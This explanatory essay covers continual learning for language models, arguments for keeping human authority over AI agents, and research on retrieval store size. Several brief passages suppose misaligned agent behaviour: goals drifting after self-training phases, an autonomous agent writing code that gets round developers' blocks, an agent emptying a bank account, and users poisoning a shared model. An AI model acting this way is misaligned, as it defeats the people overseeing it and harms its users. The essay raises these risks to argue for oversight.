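Google tested Hope at up to 1.3 billion parameters (weights), which is very small by current standards. According to The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*, Hope predicted text better than rival designs of the same size. It averaged about 58 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with about 57 for Titans, an earlier Google design, and about 52 for a standard transformer, the design behind most language models. These scores show that Hope is a competent language model but give little evidence on whether it would keep its old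 skills through months of new work. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thought that forgetting remained unsolved but that the results suggested updating at several speeds can reduce it.

### Google's sleep method

A block in Hope can still lose what it held when it updates. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to prevent this by copying a block's knowledge into a slower block before each update. The model alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new material, and a sleep phase, when it takes in little or nothing and processes what it already has. Google Research (2026) posted about the method on 27 October.

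Sleep begins with consolidation, which has three steps:

1. The system calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small group of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block. It trains only this expert, until the model with the new weights behaves like the model before the update.
3. It applies the update, clears the temporary experts from the fast block and switches on the new one.

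Like *v* in the two-weight example, the new expert holds the new lesson while the slower block's older weights stay as they were. It is also small, because it stores a large square table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. For a table 4,096 numbers wide, two thin tables of width 16 need about 131,000 numbers in total instead of 16.8 million.

The model has no outside data during sleep, so its earlier version generates the training text. The enlarged version learns to match the earlier version's next-token probabilities. It also completes passages that the earlier version generated, and is rewarded when its ending matches the original in meaning and wording.

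Behrouz and colleagues call the second stage of sleep dreaming. The model writes practice texts about what it recently learned, with some randomly chosen experts switched on so that unrelated knowledge mixes in. The system keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy's test score improves, the model gets a reward for having written that text. The procedure builds on SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data from new material, which MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes. (Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but there, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports, Claude models correct their written notes between sessions.)

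The translation test shows most directly whether the method prevents forgetting. A model learned to translate two languages absent from its training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, most of the gains disappeared when the model learned both in sequence. Hope with three stages of consolidation translated almost as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary further training did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages.

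BABILong tests whether a model can find and use facts scattered through very long texts, and Hope scored almost perfectly on it at lengths of up to ten million tokens. The other two settings were learning facts from written passages and solving competition mathematics problems. The scores below are percentages, and the mathematics scores come from a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Original model | Best other method | Sleep |
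|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 68.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 42.4 | 45.1 | 46.1 |

In the fact tests, the model answered questions about the passages without seeing them again. Sleep beat SEAL, the next best method, by two to three points. Most of the gain over the original model came from dreaming, since the scores fell to 35.7 and 36.2 without it. Even with dreaming, the model got more than half of the questions wrong, whereas an agent with a search index could have opened the passage, so a store still looks like the better place for facts. The translation result is more favourable to learning in weights, because translating an unfamiliar language takes more than looking up a passage.

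Behrouz and colleagues also report an 80 per cent success rate on abstract puzzles, against 72.5 per cent for SEAL. That test had only eight held-out tasks, and they had first removed tasks that standard methods could not solve.

The paper describes dreaming as self-improvement without human supervision. Nobody reviews the practice texts, but the reward depends on a test score, and someone has to choose the test and provide a way to mark it. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's post states that the method runs within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define. The model can't choose to practise contract law when its clients need it. The "new" experts can also exist from the start, switched off until a sleep phase needs them, in which case the developers have set the capacity for new lessons in advance. The method removes some human work from training, mainly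 preparing examples, but the developers still decide what the model is trained to do.

Another paper titled *Language Models Need Sleep*, by a separate group (Lee, McLeish and colleagues), describes a different method. While offline, the model reads its recent context several times, stores it in a set of fast-changing weights and then clears the context. The aim is to reduce the computation that long tasks need while a user is waiting, by moving it offline.

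Douglas's forecast is hard to score, partly because he did not define "satisfying" in the quoted remark. By early November 2026, Google had a promising method that its researchers had tested on small models, but Search Engine Journal notes that nobody outside the team had replicated the results. Google had not announced a plan to use the method in a product. This is well short of a model that learns an editor's job over six months, although AI companies may have unpublished methods that work better.

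### Combining notes and weights

Since a store seems better for facts and weights may be better for skills, a system could use both. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose a design that combines a core model for general skills, a working memory for what matters to the current task, and a long-term memory for facts and past experiences.

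The agent learns quickly by writing to its long-term memory and retrieving from it. It replays those records only occasionally, after it has gathered enough experience, and trains the core model on what they have in common. In the accounting example, the correction about the delivery van would go into long-term memory the same day. After a year of similar corrections, training might improve the core model's general ability to tell an asset from an expense. The agent would then need to look up fewer old cases, and could compress or delete some of them.

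Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a memory store and weight updates each fail on their own. If the model stays frozen, its store must grow without limit or discard details that may turn out to matter, and the model can't adapt to a deep change in its work. If everything the model learns goes into its weights, frequent updates cause forgetting and can make training unstable. They also warn that using a separate neural network as memory may only move the forgetting from the main model to that network.

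Their design is a plan, and no results yet show that the parts work together. It also leaves open how the agent should decide what to store, what to forget and when to train. Developers could write those rules, or the model could learn them. Dorovatas and colleagues think an autonomous learner must learn them, but leave how to do this as a separate research problem. Until someone solves it, people will probably write many of the rules, as they do for existing memory systems.

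### Cost, consistency and testing

A model that learns as it works needs extra computation for every update, and Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not reported how much one sleep phase takes. If a phase takes nearly as much as a training run, frequent sleep won't be practical even if the method works. Using small added experts should reduce the computation, but dreaming trains a separate copy of the model for each practice text that passes the filter. Computation could also limit how fast such a model improves. Patel suggested that a model able to learn as it works might quickly become a superintelligence, far more capable than people, even without better algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this might happen more slowly if learning a lot from each example takes a lot of computation.

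An operator also has to decide who shares the updates. If all customers use the same changing weights, they all benefit from what the model learns, but Letta's worry about mixing private data applies, and one company's bad habits may affect another's results. Transformer warns that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Separate weights for each customer avoid much of this, but the same request may then get different answers at different companies. Goodhart sees this as a problem of trust, because businesses expect software to keep working as it did before.

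Errors are harder to remove once a model has trained on them. Suppose the accounting agent has recorded vans as repairs for three weeks. If the mistake is only in its notes, the accountant can correct it in a minute. If the agent has already trained on those notes, someone must remove the false lesson from the weights without damaging the rest, which remains an open research problem. A sensible company would therefore have a person check important lessons before the agent trains on them, so this kind of learning could increase the need for human correction, at least for a time.

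Testing is difficult for a similar reason. A finance director who approves an agent after a six-month trial has evidence about the model in that trial. After twenty sleep phases she has a different model, which may have lost an old skill, picked up a bad habit or even started pursuing different goals. Because the sleep method updates at set points, her staff could rerun a fixed set of old accounts after each phase and restore the previous version if the results got worse. That would catch many lost skills, but not mistakes in tasks the agent has just learned, because nobody would have written tests for them yet.

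## The view that people supply judgement and authority, not facts

When the finance director retests her agent after each sleep phase, she is deciding whether its work is good enough for her company to rely on, not giving it facts. On a third view, this kind of judgement is the main thing people contribute to AI systems, so neither a larger archive nor better learning would replace it.

Two separate arguments support this view. One is that giving a system more knowledge cannot replace people, because people mainly supply goals, standards and judgement. The other is that people should keep authority even over a system that could work without them.

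### Knowledge that never reaches the archive

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) gave an early reason to doubt that any central store could hold all the knowledge a decision needs. He granted that a planning board might have the best scientific knowledge if it appointed good experts, but argued that much useful knowledge concerns local and passing circumstances. A foreman knows that a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty. The board can't use such facts in time, and statistics leave out the small differences that matter to a particular decision. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed about the rest of the economy from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, even if they don't know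 what caused the shortage.

Searchable archives address part of Hayek's objection to central planning. A planning board had to condense thousands of reports into a table, whereas an agent can open the one email about an idle machine. Hayek argued for local decisions, but an agent could make those too, since software connected to a depot's stock system may have more information about the depot than anyone at head office. His argument still applies to facts that nobody recorded, such as an agreement made by telephone, and to what he called ends, whose relative importance only the people concerned know.

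Hayek's shipper could tell anyone who asked which steamer has room, but people can't fully put some of their knowledge into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this knowledge tacit. Most people can recognise a friend's face but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. An experienced accountant may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why, so interviewing her wouldn't get all of her skill into the store.

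The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this point to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. They expect it to take this long partly because much of what an organisation knows is tacit, so developers have to learn it by trying systems out in each industry, and sometimes in each company. This learning is even slower when mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by collecting data as they drive, but that took over two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road.

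### Deciding what to do

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI systems and specifying their tasks. Stating exactly what software should do takes a lot of effort, as people who have hired outside programmers know.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) divided software work into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means finding out what customers need and planning the product. Executing means writing and debugging code. Delivering includes testing and maintaining the code, and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. He argues that AI is shrinking execution, which he puts at about a third of the original work, and that the other parts may be growing. He compares this to the arrival of ships' engines, which replaced rowers but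 created specialised jobs in steering and navigation.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this kind of comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it's unclear what they would move to once machines did that work too. Narayanan's answer is that they would move to steering, but steering is also brain work. He thinks AI will be slow to learn it because AI does best at tasks with checkable results, and nobody has a good test for whether a product was worth building. This is a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that progress is impossible. He also expects tacit knowledge from medicine, law and other professions to reach the models gradually, over a couple of decades, so on his account it delays automation more than it prevents it.

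In October he put more weight on choice. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) accept that automation is sometimes good, but argue that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to help people and models work together.

### What a system can learn from traces

The main reply to the argument from judgement is that preferences and tacit skills leave traces in records. Suppose that over three years the accountant corrected every error above €4,000 and ignored every error below €2,500. She never wrote down a limit, but the agent can infer that it lies between those amounts, and further cases would narrow the range. She may be unable to explain why an invoice looked wrong, but her queries show which invoices did. A model could learn the pattern from enough of these queries, as language models learned everyday knowledge from ordinary text.

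Traces can also make a system look more capable than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from physicians who had already diagnosed it. An accounting agent could have the same weakness if it learned to spot bad invoices partly from the accountant's queries, and the weakness would show only when the accountant stopped checking.

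Old records may fit several rules equally well. The accountant's limit of about €3,000 could be a fixed sum or 0.1 per cent of the company's €3 million revenue. If revenue doubles, the limit stays at €3,000 under the first rule but rises to €6,000 under the second. More records from the earlier years won't show which rule she was following, but the agent can ask her, and she will probably know.

Asking doesn't help when the person hasn't made up her mind. Imagine that the company's owner is undecided between selling it next year and leaving it to her daughter, and the agent has to recommend whether to buy a new machine. The machine would bring a net gain of €200,000 if she keeps the company and a loss of €150,000 if she sells. After reading all her emails, the agent estimates a 40 per cent chance that she will sell. The expected gain is

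0.6 × €200,000 − 0.4 × €150,000 = €60,000

so the agent recommends buying. That may be a sensible bet, but it treats her choice like the weather, as something to forecast. Her emails can't contain a decision that she hasn't made. Buying the machine would also make keeping the company more attractive, so the agent would be influencing the choice it was trying to predict.

The owner could legitimately tell the agent to do what it thinks best. That would still be a human decision, though a single sentence would replace a great deal of later direction. The example therefore shows that some direction has to come from the people whose goals are at stake, but not that they have to give it often.

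If systems became much more reliable, proponents of this argument would have to concede that systems could supply most of the facts, much of the tacit skill and nearly all of the execution. Proponents could also concede that systems could catch most errors wherever people had already settled the standard, and still hold that people must choose between goals they had not yet settled. Narayanan thinks his framework holds unless some break with the past occurs, such as AI systems building better successors.

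### The case against full autonomy

The argument for people keeping authority doesn't depend on their being better at the work. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face sort systems into five levels and argue that risks to people grow as they hand over control.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
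|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole program |
| Router | When the program takes each path | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The whole process, including new code that it writes and runs | Nothing |

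Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys and news articles, then considered how greater autonomy would affect values such as privacy, accuracy and safety. Some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, grow with autonomy, but so do several risks. An agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its user, but it can also empty the account. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code might get round such a block in a way they didn't foresee.

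They illustrate the value of human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake.

The paper identifies ways autonomy could do harm but doesn't measure how likely they are. The missile case is strong evidence for an independent check before an irreversible act, but much weaker evidence for checking a cleaning bill. It is also unclear what counts as "fully autonomous". The table includes any agent that creates and runs new code, while the main text adds that the agent must do so beyond predefined constraints. A coding agent that can only work on a sealed test computer would fit the table's definition but not the main text's.

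Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous agents, in which people keep some control. Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over AGI too, and they found no clear benefit that requires giving up all control.

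### Who answers for the result

Accountability is another reason to keep people in charge. If false accounts mislead a bank, the bank needs someone who must explain what happened and who can pay or lose a position over it. An agent can produce an explanation, but it has no money or professional licence to lose. On this argument, a person or company has to answer for the accounts, and it's unfair to hold a finance director responsible for an agent's work if she couldn't inspect or stop it, so she needs the power to do both as well as to sign the accounts.

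This argument requires less human work than it may seem to. A company is already responsible for its machines without approving their every movement. Similarly, the director could take responsibility for the decision to use the agent, set its limits and check its results at the end of the month without reading each entry. But her signature would mean little if she didn't understand the process well enough to know when to withhold it.

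### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has written a form of human authority into law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of that article of the EU's AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems. Their providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

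- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

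A system can count as high-risk under Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether a person should get a loan. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws and covers AI in certain products, such as lifts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. An agent that closes a company's books would probably fall under neither annex, so any duty to have a director sign the accounts would come from other law.

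### How approval can fail

Approving everything is slow. If the accounting agent makes 4,000 entries a month and the accountant spends two minutes on each, she needs 133 hours, which is most of her working month. At ten seconds each she needs only 11 hours, but she can hardly check much in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with critics on this point. They expect that if a person must approve every action, that person will usually end up approving without checking, or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor.

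People can also defer to a system when they do have time to think. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of CORA, a retrieval system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

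In 48 cases the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. When physicians saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues don't call this indiscriminate deference, because the physicians rejected most of the wrong answers that looked unsupported. The citations may not explain the whole difference, since a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's. The result still counts against the hope that retrieval will make oversight easy, because sources that let a reviewer check an answer can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

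The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms and 12 of the 40 cases carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent.

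Part of this gap comes from what the researchers counted. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. By that measure, CORA's physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one only 3 per cent of the time (23 of 736 answers). But in the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer 17 times, or 35 per cent. This second rate is a better measure of how well a reviewer protects against the system's mistakes.

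Working conditions also affect how well people check AI advice. Under time pressure, the pathology experts didn't accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

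Competition could push companies to drop human review even where it works. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often cut safety when other people bore the harm, as in meatpacking and on steamboats, but they argue that regulation ended this by making companies bear the consequences. They also point out that Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, overtook Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. This example is encouraging, but it covers only a few companies in an industry where failures are very public. By contrast, few people outside a company would hear that its agent had recorded a van as a repair in the accounts.

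Narayanan and Kapoor would replace constant approval with other kinds of control. The accounting agent might be able to prepare payments but not send large ones, and it could stop automatically if its totals differed from the bank statement. People would reverse bad entries, audit a sample and review the cases where the agent's confidence was lowest. This takes much less time than reading 4,000 entries, and it lets reviewers focus on the entries where an error would do the most harm.

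### What greater reliability would change

A higher average score wouldn't by itself justify less oversight. Narayanan describes two agents that each succeed 70 per cent of the time. One always completes the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. The other may fail on any task, so someone has to watch all of its work. He reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply while his team's measures of reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

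Gains in reliability would make human checks harder to do well. An auditor who examines 100 random entries each month has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error if 2 per cent of entries are wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and she may go most of a year without seeing a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right.

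If a system stayed reliable when conditions changed, supporters of human authority could drop the review of small, reversible entries. Article 14 would allow lighter measures where the risk was lower. Mitchell and colleagues would have less reason to worry about inaccurate and inconsistent agents, though an attacker might still hijack an accurate one. Someone would still have to choose the limits and answer for the accounts, according to the argument for accountability.

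Narayanan thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be disastrous for human dignity and democratic government, even if the systems did exactly what their designers intended.

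## Whether a larger knowledge store keeps improving results

People who want to keep human authority over AI systems could still accept that, with a large enough knowledge store, no one would need to supply facts. That depends on whether results keep improving as the store grows. Researchers have measured this improvement since 2021, first with models that only predict text and more recently with agents that run their own searches.

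### Stores of more than a trillion tokens

Most early retrieval systems searched Wikipedia, which holds about four billion tokens. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) gave a model a store of 1.75 trillion tokens. Their model, RETRO, processes text in pieces of 64 tokens. For each piece, it looks up similar passages in the store, along with the text that followed them, and uses both to predict what comes next.

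RETRO's predictions improved greatly as its knowledge store grew. The scores below measure perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, where lower perplexity means better predictions.

| Store | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of the full store | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of the full store | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| Full store | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

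Wikipedia alone did better than a mixed store more than four times its size, presumably because its text was closer to the test articles. The last drop, to 3.92, also probably overstates the improvement. Borgeaud and colleagues had tried to remove copies of the test articles from the store, but some overlapping text remained, and RETRO could copy it. Retrieval did not improve results on mathematics problems or technical chat logs.

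Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested a simpler method that works with ordinary models. They built an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. For each question, the system put the three best passages in the prompt. With the full store, the score of Llama 2 7B (a model with 7 billion parameters) rose from 64.1 to 77.0 per cent on trivia questions and from 26.6 to 34.6 on Natural Questions, which uses real search-engine queries. Scores rose less on exams that need more reasoning, from 45.8 to 49.3 on a broad academic test and from 36.6 to 39.4 on medical questions.

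On the first three of these tests, scores rose with every increase in store size and had not levelled off at the largest size tested. But Shao and colleagues plotted store size on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the store by the same factor. A straight line on such a plot means that going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens helps as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second step adds ten times as much new text. Results can therefore keep improving while each added document helps less and less.

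Having the right documents also mattered more than having many. Wikipedia makes up about 2 per cent of the store, yet a single copy of it gave the same score on Natural Questions as the whole store, 34.6 per cent. The answers to those questions come from Wikipedia. The large store's advantage was that nobody had to know this in advance, because the search usually found suitable sources by itself.

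### Small models gain most of the benefit early

A store may give a model new information or only repeat text from its training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by comparing stores of text used to train their models with stores of text that was not. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then made stores of different sizes from the same web collection. Each larger store contained all the smaller ones, and the largest held 20 tokens per model parameter (about 7 for the 3-billion-parameter model). The system searched once per question and placed five passages in the prompt. The nine benchmarks covered common sense, science and general facts.

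A store with one token per model parameter already gave a median 91 per cent of the largest observed gain. For a model with a billion parameters, that is a billion tokens, or roughly a quarter of Wikipedia.

Singh and colleagues also built stores from the models' own training text. For models of 728 million parameters and above, these stores gave 72 to 92 per cent of the gain that came from unseen text. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from supplying information that was in a model's training text but that the model couldn't reliably recall. The benefit of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally shrank towards zero with more training. This finding doesn't carry over to a company's private files. The unseen web pages probably repeated many facts from the training pages, whereas no amount of web training includes a company's recent emails.

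Whether small or large models gain more from retrieval depends on the measure. Small, lightly trained models gained more in likelihood, the probability they gave to the correct answer, on most benchmarks, while larger models gained more in accuracy on all six multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, if retrieval doubles a small model's probability for the right answer from 2 to 4 per cent, the model will still answer incorrectly if a wrong answer rises from 5 to 7 per cent. A larger model that moves from 30 to 35 per cent may overtake a wrong answer at 32 per cent and get the question right. Accuracy is the more useful measure for an agent meant to work without human help.

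### The fitted law

Singh and colleagues summarised their likelihood results in a formula. In slightly shortened notation, it is:

*L* = *P*(*N*, *D*) − *C* · *n*^(−δ) · *s*^(−ζ) · log(1 + η*r*)

- *L* is the model's perplexity on the correct answer. A value of 1 would mean complete certainty.
- *P*(*N*, *D*) is the perplexity without retrieval, for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. It falls as either grows. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval.
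- *C* sets the overall size of the gain on a given benchmark.
- *n* is the number of parameters in billions. When δ is positive, larger models gain less.
- *s* is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by 10. When ζ is positive, models with more training gain less.
- *r* is the size of the store in billions of tokens, and η controls how small a store can be and still help.

For Natural Questions the fitted values are *C* = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 1,000,000. Take a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens. Both *n* and *s* are then 1, so their terms drop out. With one stored token per parameter, *r* = 1 and the gain is

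0.01321 × log(1,000,001) = 0.183

With 20 stored tokens per parameter, it is

0.01321 × log(20,000,001) = 0.222

The smaller store therefore gives 82 per cent of the larger store's gain. A model three times the size, trained on three times as much text, would gain about half as much from either store, because 3^(−0.604) is about 0.52.

The formula's 82 per cent is lower than the measured median of 91. The same calculation gives 77 per cent for the smallest model and 89 for the largest, which are also below the median. The difference arises because the formula is logarithmic, so each doubling of the store adds the same 0.009 to the gain, while the measured gains flattened. A higher η would bring the formula closer, but η was already at the limit Singh and colleagues had set. To get 91 per cent for the billion-parameter model, η would have to be about 10¹³, and half the gain would then come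 from a store of a thousand tokens, or about two pages. The formula therefore summarises the stores they tested fairly well but is a poor guide to much smaller or larger ones.

They also tried a formula with a ceiling on the gain, and it predicted the results almost as well, with an average error of 6.30 per cent against 6.29 for the formula without a ceiling. Their measurements can't show whether a growing store would keep helping slowly or eventually stop helping.

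### Whether the two results conflict

Shao and colleagues found no levelling off, while Singh and colleagues found that the gains nearly levelled off. These findings can be reconciled, because a curve can rise steeply and then keep rising slowly for a long time. Even under Singh and colleagues' formula, a model with 7 billion parameters would gain about a third more if its store grew from 7 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion. That extrapolation goes far beyond their data, but it shows that steady gains up to a trillion tokens are compatible with large early ones.

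The stores also differed. Shao and colleagues' store mixed Wikipedia with many other sources, so a larger sample of it contained more of the pages with the answers. A larger sample of general web text may mostly repeat what a smaller sample already contains.

Neither result is much evidence of how a frontier agent would perform. The models that Singh and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards, and five passages of 900 tokens overflowed their 4,096-token context windows. One token per parameter can't be a general rule for private archives either, because a model with a trillion parameters would need a trillion tokens, far more than most companies have written. The single search is also a limitation. An agent that finds the wrong contract can read it, notice the contractor's new trading name and search again, so it may benefit more from a large store than a system that searches only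 once.

There is less evidence on store size from agents doing real jobs. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) tested an agent that looks after Kubernetes, software for running applications across many servers. Retrieving records of past cases clearly helped in at least one of three scenarios, even when the agent could choose from only five records. The data did not show that results improved steadily as the store grew. An earlier estimate of a 19 per cent gain shrank to about a third of that with a larger sample.

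### When the document is in the store but the search misses it

A store that contains the answer is still useless if the search doesn't return it, which is the selection failure that Qiu described. The problem is partly mathematical, because a system that represents each document by one vector can only return certain combinations of documents, however well it is trained. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how large the vectors have to be.

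If the vectors for four contracts have only two numbers each and are all the same length, the contracts lie on a circle, for example in the order cleaning, electricity, vans, insurance. A question is another point on the circle, and the system returns the two contracts nearest to it, which are always neighbours. If the cleaning and van contracts are the two that end in June, no question can return exactly that pair, because electricity lies between them on one side and insurance on the other. With a third number in each vector, the contracts can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, where any pair can be returned.

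For *n* documents and sets of *k*, Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions *d* (the numbers in each vector) must be at least

*d* ≥ log(number of possible sets of *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ)

if the system is to return every possible set, where 2γ is the margin by which the right documents must outscore the rest. The proof relies on the fact that two questions with different answers need vectors some distance apart, and only so many such points fit on a sphere. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, any possible pair needs at least 12 dimensions and any possible set of 1,000 needs 3,296. With a billion documents, sets of 1,000 need 6,177. Search engines for the whole web mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest vectors in research have about 4,096.

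The real requirement is higher than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the vectors directly, using the correct answers, 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions for all pairs, although the formula gives 4. They also wrote a test with very simple questions, such as who likes apples, and even the best embedding models failed it.

In practice, a company won't ask for every possible combination of its documents, and an agent can split a question into several searches. The limit also applies only to systems with one vector per document, not to keyword indexes or models that read the question and document together. The result is a good reason to combine search methods, but a weaker reason to doubt that large stores can work.

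### MEMTIER and the cost of a poor search

In *MEMTIER*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) looked for the weak point in an agent's memory by changing one part at a time. Their test had 500 questions about past conversations, with 53 conversations to search for each. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 5 per cent of the questions correctly without the memory and 38.2 per cent with it.

A much larger model didn't help when tested with a simpler version of the memory. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 23.4 per cent and the small model scored 25.2, a difference within sampling error. MEMTIER ranks notes by adding a keyword score to smaller signals, such as a note's age and whether it had been useful before. Sidik and Rokach used reinforcement learning to adjust the weight of each signal, but accuracy stayed at 38.2 per cent. The keyword score was so much larger than the other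 signals that the adjustments didn't change which notes ranked highest. The failure of this one scoring formula doesn't show that systems in general can't learn to search better.

Supplying the right conversations directly raised accuracy from 35 to 55 per cent on a sample of 100 questions. Sidik and Rokach conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but 45 per cent of the answers were still wrong even when the model had the right conversations. They report this test only for the small model, and a larger one might have made better use of the conversations. The marking may also have been too strict, since it compared strings of words and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently.

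A smaller set of facts gave better results than a larger one. Accuracy was 38.2 per cent when a language model extracted about three facts per question from the conversations, compared with 25.2 per cent when simple rules extracted about 509.

### Giving the model more text

Putting more text into the context window could make a system less dependent on good ranking. The smallest RETRO model improved with up to 10 retrieved passages per piece of text and the largest with up to 40, but results got worse beyond that. In MEMTIER, doubling the space for notes from 300 to 600 tokens raised accuracy by three points, whereas varying the number of notes from one to eight made little difference.

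Qiu cites a formula by Montgomery and colleagues in which performance rises with context length, but by less and less, and then drops when the text no longer fits in the context window. The formula is based on three tasks, so other tasks may behave differently. Results from Google's Hope prototype suggest that better designs might also make long contexts more useful.

An agent's long context is often a sign that its search is going badly. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) compared agents as their document collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. One agent searched the raw files with terminal commands. As the collection grew, unhelpful matches and error messages could pile up in its context, and it used more text and got fewer answers right. An agent with an index used about the same amount of text at every size, and its accuracy stayed between 70 and 74 per cent.

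### What a better retriever adds

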